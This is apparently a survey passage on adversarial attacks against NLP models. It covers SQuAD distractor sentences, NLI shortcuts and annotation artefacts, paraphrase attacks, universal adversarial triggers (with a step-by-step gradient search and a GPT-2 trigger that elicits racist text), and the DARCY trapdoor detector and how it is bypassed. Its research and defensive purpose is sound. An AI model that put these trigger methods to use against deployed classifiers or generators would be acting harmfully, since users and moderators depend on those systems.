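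Jia and Liang tested 1,000 questions. They developed the attacks on four models, two versions each of BiDAF and Match-LSTM, then ran the two sentence attacks on twelve more. These are the average F1 scores:

| Added text | All sixteen models | First four models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 75.7 | 92.6 |
| AddSent | 36.4 | 31.3 | 79.5 |
| AddOneSent | 46.6 | 43.4 | 89.2 |
| AddAny | not tested | 6.7 | not tested |
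| AddCommon | not tested | 46.1 | not tested |

AddAny lowered scores the most, but its strings were specific to one model. Strings that cut a BiDAF model's score to 4.8 left a Match-LSTM model at 58.4. AddSent's sentences transferred much better. Sentences chosen to lower the same BiDAF model's score cut the Match-LSTM model's score to 32.7, close to the 27.3 from sentences chosen for Match-LSTM itself.

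People also lost 13.1 points under AddSent, but most of this loss comes from how errors are counted. Suppose readers get 5% of questions wrong through carelessness and the distractors don't affect them. If each question comes in five versions and a mistake on any version counts as a failure, the failure rate is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. AddOneSent uses one version per question, and people lost only 3.4 points on it.

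The errors also support this conclusion. When people got a question wrong under AddSent that they had answered correctly without a distractor, they took their answer from the added sentence only 27.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the four models.

AddSent's score is still a fair measure of how a model would do against an attacker who can try several sentences. AddOneSent's scores, 46.6 for models and 89.2 for people, are better for comparing models with people.

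Jia and Liang also read 100 of the distractors that had fooled a BiDAF model. In one case, AddSent had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", so the distractor did contradict the correct answer. Seven others had minor grammatical errors.

### Matching words instead of meanings

The models failed because they were overstable, meaning they mistook sentences that shared words with the question for answers to it. For example, they treated a distractor about NBC's foreign distribution as an answer to a similarly worded question about ABC's domestic distribution. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, attribute this to the training data. Most SQuAD questions resemble the sentence that contains their answer, so a model that looks for similar wording is rarely wrong during training.

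The questions on which models resisted AddSent fit this explanation. When one BiDAF model kept its correct answer, the question and the original paragraph shared a four-word sequence 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.0% when the attack succeeded. The model also did better on short questions. Changing one word of a short question can produce a distractor that looks little like it, while a long question still shares many words with its distractor.

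### Learning to ignore the last sentence

An obvious defense is to add distractor sentences to the training data. Jia and Liang trained a BiDAF model this way, using the raw sentences from the first three steps of AddSent because crowdsourcing a full training set would have cost too much. The model's F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, while its score on ordinary questions barely changed.

They then moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used a different set of fake answers. The retrained model scored 39.2, only slightly above the 34.3 it scored without the extra training. Every distractor in the training data was at the end of the paragraph and used one of a few fake answers, so the model could learn to avoid them without getting better at understanding the question.

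Wang and Bansal tested this explanation on a stronger model, which combined BiDAF with a self-attention layer and ELMo's context-dependent embeddings. In one training set, all the distractors came last. In another, called AddSentDiverse, each distractor had a random position and a fake answer drawn from all SQuAD answers of the right type. Distractors made up 20% of the training examples in both sets. In the last column, the distractors have a new set of fake answers as well as a new position.

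| Training data | No distractor | At the end | At the start | Random position | At the start, new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| Distractors at the end | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

The position of the distractors mattered much more than their fake answers. A model trained on randomly placed distractors with the original fake answers still scored 73.65 on the test with new fake answers. Giving the model two extra inputs per word, indicating whether a synonym or antonym of the word appeared in the other text, raised its AddSent score from 76.95 to 78.91. Without distractors in the training data, the same inputs also added about two points.

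All of these tests use distractors that AddSent's rules produced, so they do not show how the model would handle other kinds. Even adding more distractors of the same kind can sharply lower a model's score. *Power in Numbers* (2024) trained a small version of ELECTRA, a transformer similar to BERT, on paragraphs with one distractor at the end. The model scored 84.2 on paragraphs of that form, but below 35 with two to five distractors at the end and below 26 with distractors at the start. Training on four or five distractors per paragraph raised the scores above 75 with zero to five distractors at the end, and above 70 on most tests with distractors at the start.

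### Later reading models

Models that scored higher on SQuAD did not always score higher on AddSent. Before training on distractors, Wang and Bansal's model scored 84.65 on SQuAD, higher than any of the sixteen models in the original study. It scored 42.45 on AddSent, below Mnemonic Reader's 46.6, the highest AddSent score of the sixteen. Wang and Bansal also cite an AddSent score of 51.4 for FusionNet, a model that combines several levels of attention. *QANet* (2018) reports a model that scored 84.6 on SQuAD's test set but only matched Mnemonic Reader on the adversarial questions.

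Transformers did better. *Models in the Loop* (2021) found that ELECTRA was considerably more robust than RoBERTa on AddSent and AddOneSent when both were trained only on SQuAD. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) report that ELECTRA-base, which has 110 million parameters, exactly matched the correct answer on 85.46% of SQuAD questions and 68.90% of AddSent questions. Exact match is a stricter measure than F1. A smaller ELECTRA scored 78.16% and 53.99%. Both models are tiny by 2026 standards, so these results are a poor guide to how current language models handle distractors.

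After fine-tuning on a mixture of SQuAD and AddSent examples, ELECTRA-base scored 88.43% on AddSent and 89.97% on SQuAD. These scores probably overstate the improvement. The original AddSent questions come from SQuAD's development set, which Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh also used for testing, so the model may have trained on some of the test questions. The fine-tuning examples also contained the same kind of distractor as the test examples.

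Researchers disagree about whether making small, gradient-based changes to a model's embeddings during training, without adding any sentences, can teach it to resist distractors. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) found that this method improved results on ordinary data but did not defend against distractors. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) reports that the method raised RoBERTa's F1 on both AddSent and AddOneSent by about 5%, and that a modified method added about 1% more.

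### One word that changes the answer

Researchers also tested entailment models for overstability, using edits that change the correct label. In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) paired sentences from SNLI's training data with copies that differed by one word or short noun phrase. Changing "The man is holding a saxophone" to "The man is holding an electric guitar" gave a contradiction, because both sentences in an SNLI pair are taken to describe the same event. Replacing a word with a synonym or a more general term usually gave an entailment.

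Every replacement word appeared in SNLI's training data, so the models could not fail just because a word was new to them. Three crowdworkers checked each pair, and Glockner and colleagues discarded the pair if any worker found the new sentence incorrect or ungrammatical. They estimated human accuracy at 94.1% on the remaining pairs, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's own test set.

| System | SNLI | New pairs |
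|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| KIM (ESIM with WordNet relations) | 88.6% | 83.5% |
| WordNet rules alone | not applicable | 85.8% |

Contradictions make up 7,164 of the 8,193 new pairs, so the totals mostly reflect how many contradictions each system missed. A program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4%, more than any system in the table. ESIM scored 99.7% on synonyms, but this is weak evidence that it recognised them, since it also tended to answer "entailment" when two sentences with different meanings shared most of their words.

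ESIM did best on words it had seen in similar pairs during training. It was right 98.5% of the time when the same two words had appeared in at least 100 training contradictions, and 40.2% when they had appeared in none. It scored 96.1% on colours but 3.3% on planets, which rarely appear in SNLI. Similar embeddings also led to errors. Decomposable Attention, which does not adjust its embeddings during training, was right on 46.2% of contradictions when the two words had a similarity between 0.5 and 0.6, and on 20.2% when it was above 0.9.

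Some later models did no better overall. *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders* (2018) reports 65.1% for its own model and 65.6% for InferSent, another sentence encoder.

### When every word overlaps

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested entailment models on sentences where word matching gives the wrong answer. Their dataset, HANS, targets three shortcuts a model might use to decide that one sentence entails another. They wrote 30 templates and generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each. The targeted shortcut gives the right label for half of the pairs and the wrong label for the rest. The table shows BERT's accuracy after training on MNLI.

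| Shortcut: assume entailment if the second sentence is... | Pair that the shortcut gets wrong | Accuracy when the shortcut is right | Accuracy when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken run of words from the first | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
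| a complete grammatical unit of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would give 50% in every cell. BERT averaged about 55% over the whole dataset because it answered "entailment" almost every time, rather than guessing. It had scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. Three older models, including ESIM, got at most 14% right in each group of pairs where a shortcut fails.

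Training on MNLI does little to discourage these shortcuts. The word-overlap shortcut works for 2,158 training pairs and fails for 261. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contains a negation that is missing from the second, so a model could keep the shortcut and learn to answer "contradiction" when it finds such a negation.

HANS is also harder for people than MNLI. Crowdworkers scored 76% after McCoy and colleagues excluded those who had failed simple control questions, and three linguists scored 97%. But the crowdworkers scored about the same whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so they probably weren't relying on the same shortcuts as the models.

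Adding 30,000 similar pairs to the training data, an increase of about 8%, brought BERT to 100% on all three groups without lowering its MNLI accuracy. As with distractors, the model may have learned the patterns in the extra data instead of the general rule. To test this, McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of training. BERT then scored 97% on one of the omitted non-entailment templates but 0% on sentences like "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors". The training data still contained passive sentences that did not entail the second sentence, so BERT may have learned that passive sentences never do.

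### Finding rewriting rules that fool a model

Paraphrases test for the opposite fault, oversensitivity. Jia and Liang had avoided this approach because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, generated paraphrases by translating English sentences into Portuguese and French and back. Their program runs the target model on each paraphrase to see if the prediction changes.

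To estimate whether a paraphrase $x'$ means the same as the original $x$, they compare how likely the translation system is to produce each of them from $x$:

$$S(x, x') = \min\left(1, \frac{P(x' \mid x)}{P(x \mid x)}\right)$$

If the system returns the original sentence with probability 0.02 and a paraphrase with probability 0.005, the paraphrase scores 0.25. Dividing by the original's probability, $P(x \mid x)$, is necessary because the system splits probability among a sentence's good paraphrases. If there are many, each would otherwise score lower than the only good paraphrase of another sentence. Ribeiro and colleagues used crowdworkers' judgements to set the minimum score at 0.0008, so an accepted paraphrase can be over a thousand times less likely than the original.

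The program then looks for rules that work on many inputs. If changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" fools the model, the program proposes replacing "What" with "Which", as well as narrower rules that apply only before "color" or before any noun. It tests each rule on other sentences and keeps the rules whose results meet the minimum score at least 90% of the time. The broadest rule fails because it also produces "Which is he doing?" From the remaining rules, the program repeatedly picks the one that adds most to the total score of the paraphrases that fool the model, counting only the best paraphrase for each input, so that it doesn't choose several rules that expose the same errors.

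| Task | Rule | Correct predictions that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | "?" becomes "??" | 3% |
| Reading comprehension | "What is" or "What has" becomes "What's" | 2% |
| Questions about images | "What" before a noun becomes "Which" | 3.9% |
| Questions about images | "color" becomes "colour" | 2.2% |
| Film reviews | "movie" becomes "film" | 2% |
| Film reviews | "is" becomes "was" | 4% |

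Each rule affects few predictions, but an ordinary user could trigger any rule by accident. The training data for the model that answers questions about images contained no questions beginning with "Which".

To test individual paraphrases, Ribeiro and colleagues had at least ten crowdworkers rate how close each one was to the original, and accepted it if the median rating was at least 4 out of 5. The program's top choice fooled the model and passed this test for 36% of questions about images and 26% of film-review sentences. People who wrote their own paraphrases, with ten attempts each, succeeded 34% and 25% of the time. People choosing among the program's top five did best, at 45% and 33%. The totals used for these percentages include texts for which nobody found a paraphrase that fooled the model, so the percentages are lower than the acceptance rate for paraphrases that did fool it.

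Experts accepted an average of 17.32 out of 20 rules for film reviews but only 8.69 out of 20 for questions about images. The rules for image questions more often referred to parts of speech, which makes them harder to judge. Ribeiro and colleagues then applied the most widely accepted rules to the training data and retrained the models. The share of correct predictions that those rules could flip fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for image questions and to 3.4% for reviews, with little change in ordinary accuracy. They tested the retrained models with the same rules they had used in retraining, so the improvement may not extend to other paraphrases.

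### Changing the structure of a sentence

Translating a sentence into another language and back often changes a few words but leaves its structure unchanged. *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) introduced SCPN, a system that rewrites a sentence in a chosen grammatical form. For example, it changed "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" to "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". An LSTM classified the original correctly but misclassified the paraphrase.

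SCPN was trained on more than 50 million pairs of English sentences. Each pair contained an English sentence from a Czech-English collection and an English translation of its Czech counterpart. A parser labelled the grammatical structure of each sentence. SCPN was given one sentence of a pair and the structure of the second, and learned to produce the second.

A complete structure is too detailed for a user to specify, so the user chooses a template that gives only its top two levels, such as a prepositional phrase followed by a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. One network fills in the rest of the structure, and a second writes a sentence to match. The program discards outputs that share too few words with the original or whose embeddings differ too much from the original's.

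Not every template suits every sentence, and forcing a sentence into an unsuitable one can damage its meaning. In a test of 100 outputs, crowdworkers rated 62.3% as grammatical paraphrases, 19.3% as ungrammatical paraphrases and 18.3% as not paraphrases at all. Ordinary back-translation did about as well, with 65.0% rated as grammatical paraphrases.

Iyyer and colleagues then used ten templates to paraphrase each sentence and counted an attack as successful if any paraphrase changed a correct prediction. They compared these paraphrases with ten back-translations of the same sentence. They tested both methods on SST and SICK, an entailment dataset of short, simple sentences. They measured validity as the percentage of crowdworkers' labels that matched the original label, using 100 successful examples for each method and dataset.

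| Dataset | Method | Sentences broken | Validity | Sentences broken after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% | 31.4% |
| SST | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% | 20.0% |
| SICK | SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% | 19.8% |
| SICK | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% | 11.2% |

Multiplying the first two percentages in each row gives a rough estimate of how often each method produced a valid adversarial example. On SST, SCPN did so for about 32% of sentences, compared with 14% for back-translation. On SICK, the figures were 26% and 17%. SCPN's advantage therefore doesn't come only from changing more labels.

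Some invalid paraphrases left out part of the original sentence. For example, SCPN changed the opening of a review from "moody, heartbreaking, and filmed in a natural, unforced style" to "so he's filmed in a natural, unforced style", dropping two of the words that expressed the reviewer's opinion.

Retraining the classifiers on SCPN's paraphrases reduced the attack's success rate without lowering accuracy on ordinary sentences, but the retrained SST model still failed on nearly a third of the sentences. Iyyer and colleagues used the same templates in training and testing, and they warn that the improvement applies only to those templates.

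## Trigger phrases that work on any input

A universal trigger is a fixed sequence of tokens that pushes a model towards a chosen output when someone adds it to almost any input. Ribeiro and colleagues' rules could also fool a model on many texts, but a rule that changes "movie" to "film" does nothing to a text without "movie". Finding a trigger usually requires a model's gradients and a collection of sample texts, but once one person has found it, others can paste it into their own spam or fake news without needing either.

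*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term and the best-known method for finding triggers. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes two similar projects from 2019. Behjati and colleagues also looked for word sequences that lower a classifier's accuracy when added to any sentence. Gao and Oates instead found a single small shift that causes errors when added to the embedding of every token.

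### Searching for a trigger

The attacks in earlier sections mostly look for an edit that works on one text. This search looks for a trigger $a$ that works on average across a dataset $D$:

$$\min_{a} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(a; x))\big]$$

Here $a; x$ is the text $x$ with the trigger in front, $f$ is the model and $\tilde{y}$ is the label the attacker wants. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model gives that label a high probability. To make positive reviews look negative, $D$ contains only positive reviews and $\tilde{y}$ is "negative". If a trigger gives "negative" a probability of 0.2 on one review and 0.5 on another, the losses are −ln 0.2 = 1.61 and −ln 0.5 = 0.69, which average 1.15. A trigger that raises both probabilities to 0.6 lowers the average to 0.51, and the model labels both reviews negative.

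The search works as follows:

1. Choose a length, such as three words, and start with "the the the".
2. Put the trigger in front of every text in a batch, run the model forwards and backwards, and average the gradient at each trigger position over the batch.
3. Use the average gradient to estimate how much each word in the vocabulary would change the loss at each position, and shortlist the best 20 or so.
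4. Work through the positions from left to right. Run the model on the batch with each shortlisted word in place, and keep the trigger with the lowest loss, or the best few.
5. Repeat with new batches until the trigger stops improving, then test it on texts the search did not use.

Step 3 uses HotFlip's estimate of the change in loss, which is the dot product of the gradient and the difference between the new and current embeddings. Suppose the current word's embedding is (0.1, 0.3) and the average gradient is (0.5, −0.2). A candidate at (−0.4, 0.2) differs from the current word by (−0.5, −0.1), so the estimate is (−0.5) × 0.5 + (−0.1) × (−0.2) = −0.23. For a candidate at (0.2, 0.9), the difference is (0.1, 0.6) and the estimate is −0.07. Both candidates should lower the loss, but the first ranks higher because it should lower the loss more.

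This search looks for changes that most reduce the loss for the attacker's label, whereas HotFlip looks for those that most increase the loss for the correct label. Averaging over a batch also favours words that work on most texts over words that work very well on a few.

Step 4 is a beam search if it keeps more than one trigger at a time. Wallace and colleagues found that beam search made little or no difference for classifiers but helped considerably in reading comprehension.

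### Film reviews and sentence pairs

The first target was an LSTM trained on SST. Wallace and colleagues barred the search from using a list of sentiment words, since adding "amazing" to a negative review could change its correct label. The search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%.

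Longer triggers lowered accuracy more. Accuracy on positive reviews fell to 46% with a one-word trigger and 13% with a ten-word trigger. Another model used ELMo, which builds its embeddings from characters, so the search could include made-up words. A meaningless four-character string cut that model's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%.

In the entailment tests, the trigger was a single word placed before the second sentence of each SNLI pair. The search for triggers used the average gradients of two models, ESIM and Decomposable Attention. Transfer was tested on a version of Decomposable Attention with ELMo embeddings. The table shows accuracy without a trigger and the average accuracy with the five triggers listed for each label.

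| Correct label | ESIM | Decomposable Attention | With ELMo (not used in the search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.5% → 0.8% | 89.5% → 0.5% | 90.9% → 0.6% |
| Neutral | 84.6% → 3.8% | 79.7% → 16.0% | 83.0% → 19.0% |
| Contradiction | 86.3% → 78.3% | 84.8% → 66.6% | 85.2% → 65.8% |

The word "nobody" made Decomposable Attention label 99.43% of entailment pairs as contradictions. Wallace and colleagues write that the ELMo model lost the most accuracy, although the search for triggers never used that model. This is true for entailment and contradiction pairs, but ESIM lost more on neutral pairs.

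Entailment predictions are easy to break. When Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, they also tried a few hand-picked words. "Spaghetti" cut accuracy on entailment pairs from 91.0% to 19.6%. A sentence follows from another only if it adds nothing new, so an unexpected word can be a fair reason to reject entailment. We therefore learn less about the model from the near-zero scores than from the sentiment results.

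### Questions with a planted answer

For SQuAD, Wallace and colleagues put the trigger at the start of the paragraph. Each trigger contained a planted answer, which they fixed in advance, and a search found the words around it. The planted answers were "new york" for "where" questions, "january 2014" for "when", "donald trump" for "who" and a violent phrase for "why". An attack succeeded only if the model gave exactly the planted answer.

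Each of these triggers has to work on every question of its type, whereas AddSent's distractors each resemble a particular question. In each cell below, the first figure is the success rate with the planted answer alone and the second is the rate with the full trigger. The search for triggers used only the first model, BiDAF.

| Question | BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with character filters |
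|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% → 31.6% | 3.2% → 14.2% | 12.9% → 49.7% | 0.0% → 20.6% |
| Who | 13.8% → 48.3% | 14.5% → 21.9% | 1.0% → 4.2% | 10.4% → 15.4% |
| When | 28.6% → 44.0% | 19.2% → 20.8% | 26.5% → 31.4% | 7.7% → 18.0% |
| Where | 16.9% → 46.7% | 5.4% → 9.4% | 0.6% → 5.9% | 0.2% → 9.4% |

Some of the apparent transfer comes from the planted answer. QANet gave the planted date for 20.8% of "when" questions with the full trigger and for 19.2% with the date alone. Using two BiDAF models in the search improved transfer in several cases. For example, success on "where" questions against the ELMo model rose from 5.9% to 30.7%.

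According to the paper's abstract, a trigger made a model answer 72% of "why" questions with the violent phrase. This appears to be the 72.9% that Wallace and colleagues obtained against the ELMo model after shortening the trigger. They queried that model to choose which words to remove, so the figure does not show how well a trigger transfers to a model the attacker cannot query. The figure is also based on only 155 "why" questions.

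The triggers worked mainly because the models select answers of the type the question calls for. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, such as "who?", BiDAF chose the planted answer every time for three of the question types and 96.0% of the time for "why". The exact answer mattered less, since the attack still succeeded 49.2% of the time when they replaced "new york" with "los angeles" without searching for a new trigger.

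### The GPT-2 experiment

Wallace and colleagues also attacked GPT-2, a language model that continues a text one token at a time. Generated text has no correct label, so they aimed to change its content. They searched for six tokens that would make racist text as probable as possible, whatever the user wrote next. Thirty racist statements they had written themselves were enough to guide the search, and the search worked about as well without sample user inputs.

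The resulting sequence was nonsensical. They used the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to generate 100 continuations of the trigger alone and judged 63% explicitly racist. One of the trigger's tokens names an ethnic group, but that token alone led to explicit racism in only 2 of 100 samples. The same trigger also worked on the 345-million-parameter version, where they judged 58% of continuations explicitly racist.

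These percentages are approximate. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are subjective, and the four categories they report for the smaller model add up to 110%. The samples also had no user input after the trigger, so the figures do not measure how often the trigger works in front of ordinary text, although the paper gives examples where it does.

### Annotation artefacts

The entailment triggers point to a problem in SNLI itself. SNLI's creators showed crowdworkers a sentence, called the premise, and asked them to write three others, called hypotheses: one that follows from the premise, one that might be true and one that contradicts it. Many workers saved effort by reusing the same tricks, and so accidentally left patterns that give away the label, known as annotation artefacts.

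The workers' instructions may have suggested some of these patterns. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors" and the sample neutral sentence was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick". Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that workers often did the same, replacing specific words with general ones for entailment and adding a purpose for neutral sentences. They often used negation for contradictions.

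Gururangan and colleagues measured how much these habits reveal about the labels by training a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of SNLI pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. ESIM, which uses both sentences, scored 92.6% on the pairs that the simple classifier got right and 71.3% on those it got wrong.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how strongly a single word is associated with a label:

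$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if word $w$ appears with label $c$ as often as expected by chance. Suppose the three labels are equally common and a word appears in 1,000 hypotheses, 900 of them contradictions. Its PMI with contradiction is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.333), or about 0.99. A word that appears only once, in a contradiction, scores ln 3, or 1.10, although a single appearance is weak evidence of a pattern. Gururangan and colleagues therefore add 100 to every word-label count, which lowers the common word's score to about 0.84 and the rare word's to about 0.01.

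Wallace and colleagues ranked SNLI's words in this way and compared the ranking with their triggers. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction, and most other triggers ranked near the top for the label they produced. A few ranked lower, such as "conspicuous", a trigger for entailment that ranked above only 22% of the vocabulary.

They also tried words with high pointwise mutual information (PMI) as triggers, without running a search. "No" cut Decomposable Attention's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.26%, and "tv" cut it to 1.45%. Adding "no" may reverse the meaning of a sentence, but adding "tv" does not, so the effect of "tv" is better evidence that the model relied on artefacts.

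SQuAD's triggers were less closely related to word counts. "Because" is the word most strongly associated with the text around answers to "why" questions, and it appears in the "why" trigger. But triggers built from such words worked only slightly better than the planted answer alone.

Contradiction predictions were harder to change. Wallace and colleagues suspect that this is because the models favour entailment when the two sentences share many words, as in HANS. A fixed trigger is the same for every input, so it cannot copy words from each premise to increase the overlap. With Decomposable Attention, adding "joyously" increased the share of contradiction pairs labelled neutral from 10.1% to 29.0%, while the share labelled entailment fell from 5.1% to almost zero. Adding an unrelated word can even improve accuracy, as in Arockiaraj and colleagues' tests, where "spaghetti" raised accuracy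 on contradictions from 79.5% to 89.7%.

This resistance depends partly on the trigger's length. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) ran Wallace and colleagues' search with eight words instead of one, and ESIM's accuracy on contradictions fell from 79.83% to 23.02%.

Other entailment datasets also have artefacts. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) cites a study by Poliak and colleagues in which models given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. Careful writing helps reduce these artefacts. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, the three words most revealing of the label were all negations in text by ordinary annotators, compared with one of three in text by experts.

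Models still learn these patterns from SNLI. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the strongest clues to contradiction for a hypothesis-only model were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". Training that gave less weight to pairs with obvious clues improved SNLI accuracy by 0.20 percentage points, but the SNLI test is unlikely to show much benefit because its sentences contain the same clues.

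### When the trigger changes the answer

If adding the trigger word "nobody" to an entailed sentence makes it false, a model that answers "contradiction" may be right. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, found the same problem in fact checking, where a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Their search for one-word triggers found words such as "nothing" and "nobody", and eight of the 18 strongest triggers were negations.

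They then added a second objective to the search, so that it had to fool the fact checker while keeping each claim similar to the original, as estimated by a separate model. The fact checker's average F1 on supported claims was 0.938 without a trigger. Triggers meant to turn "supports" into "refutes" lowered it to 0.060 when they came from the ordinary search and to 0.702 when they came from the new one.

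Much of the original attack's success on these claims may therefore have come from changing the correct answer. The similarity objective did not fully solve this problem, because it still allowed "never", which reduced F1 to 0.048.

Atanasova and colleagues also had GPT-2 write complete claims around the trigger words, so that the words would fit the sentence. For example, it used the trigger word "already" in a claim that a chemist "was already awarded the Nobel Prize". Because GPT-2 often failed to write a claim with the intended label, two people labelled every claim and a third settled disagreements. The fact checker scored 0.635 on claims built with the new triggers, compared with 0.866 on ordinary claims. This drop is smaller than the one caused by the original triggers, but it is better evidence of real errors.

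### Making triggers look natural

A common objection to universal triggers is that they are gibberish. Ordinary reviews don't begin with "zoning tapping fiennes", and a simple filter could reject it. Song and colleagues report that the words in this trigger appear an average of 14 times in SST's training data, compared with 6,700 times for words in ordinary reviews.

Odd wording matters less when a text is long or when no person reads it before the classifier does. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, attacked a fake-news detector that was 75% accurate. Adding three words to the end of each article cut accuracy to 5% on real news and 16% on fake news. They asked 78 people to rate articles for readability from 1 to 10, and the average rating changed by less than one point at every length tested. But readable text can still look suspicious, and they did not ask whether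 readers noticed anything wrong.

Song and colleagues tried to remove the gibberish by searching for phrases instead of separate words. They used a text generator that turns a list of random numbers, $n$, into a phrase. After adding the phrase to a batch of texts, the program adjusts the numbers to raise the loss for the correct label $y$:

$$n \leftarrow \Pi\big[n + \eta \nabla_n \mathcal{L}(f(a; x), y)\big]$$

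The step size is $\eta$, and $\Pi$ keeps the numbers within a distance of 10 of where they started. Without that limit, the generator may produce nonsense. The program runs this search from 256 random starting points and picks the phrase that best combines low classifier accuracy with low GPT-2 loss. Low GPT-2 loss is a sign of ordinary English.

One resulting phrase was "the accident forced the empty windows shut down". The table compares classifier accuracy under eight-word triggers from both methods.

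| Texts | No trigger | Natural trigger | Wallace and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, positive | 89.00% | 26.95% | 15.51% |
| SST, negative | 82.57% | 8.55% | 2.85% |
| SNLI, entailment | 89.76% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| SNLI, neutral | 86.52% | 3.26% | 0.00% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 79.83% | 26.78% | 23.02% |

The success rate fell by at most about 11 percentage points. Crowdworkers shown one trigger from each method chose the new one as more natural 77.78% of the time. When they judged complete texts individually, they called 44.27% of those with the new triggers natural, compared with 22.84% for the older method and 83.11% for unaltered texts.

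A meaningful phrase can also be less valid than a meaningless one, because it can change the correct label. The trigger for entailment pairs describes some women taking a photo last month. If the premise doesn't mention this, the hypothesis no longer follows from it, and entailment is no longer the correct label. Song and colleagues' human study measured naturalness but not validity, so many of the answers counted as wrong in the table's 0.00% result may be correct.

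Arockiaraj and colleagues found the same weakness in sentiment classification. They wanted "sensible" triggers, so they allowed only certain sequences of parts of speech, such as an adverb, an adjective and a noun, and penalised phrases to which GPT-2 assigned a low probability. The triggers cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to as low as 4%, and on negative reviews from 89% to 12%.

One trigger for positive reviews was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". Unlike Wallace and colleagues, they had not excluded sentiment words. A review that starts with this phrase is no longer clearly positive. Even the hand-written trigger "bad bad bad" lowered accuracy to 37.8%. The results show that a classifier responds to strong opinions, as it should, so they are not good evidence that natural triggers have improved.

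The same project repeatedly generated new triggers and trained the model on them. After 100 rounds, the model's accuracy on negative reviews under attack had risen from 3.0% to 48.8%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary reviews. The model may simply have learned to discount praise at the start of a review, which would be a mistake if the reviewer meant it.

### Setting traps for the search

Most detectors designed for other attacks are poor at finding triggers. Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser, for example, did little better than chance in Le and colleagues' tests because trigger words are usually spelled correctly. Le and colleagues designed DARCY, which plants weaknesses in the model for an attacker to find.

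DARCY chooses a few trapdoor words for each label, such as "queen gambit" for "positive". It adds them to some negative training reviews, labels those reviews positive and trains the classifier on them along with the ordinary data. The trapdoor words then push the classifier strongly towards "positive", so a trigger search is likely to find them or words with a similar effect. A second network learns to recognise that effect from the classifier's internal output and flags any text that produces it.

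Le and colleagues tested DARCY against attackers who tried to avoid the trapdoors by skipping the 20 best candidates at each step. With five trapdoor words per label, DARCY caught 85% to 100% of attacks across four datasets and two kinds of model, and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 9.3% of ordinary texts. With a single trapdoor word, it caught only 1.6% of attacks on BERT in the SST test.

Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem if attacks are rare. On the MR film reviews, DARCY caught 85.3% of attacks on BERT and flagged 4.0% of ordinary reviews. If one review in 1,000 contained a trigger, DARCY would produce about 40 false alarms for every attack. In a simpler method, the defender runs the trigger search and trains a detector on the results. This caught 95.2% of attacks in the same test, with almost the same false-alarm rate.

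DARCY also depends on keeping the detector secret. An attacker with access to the detector can search for triggers that fool both it and the classifier. Detection fell sharply under this attack, however many trapdoors the model contained. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) describes an attack that uses triggers whose effect inside the classifier resembles that of ordinary text, so they do not activate the trapdoors.

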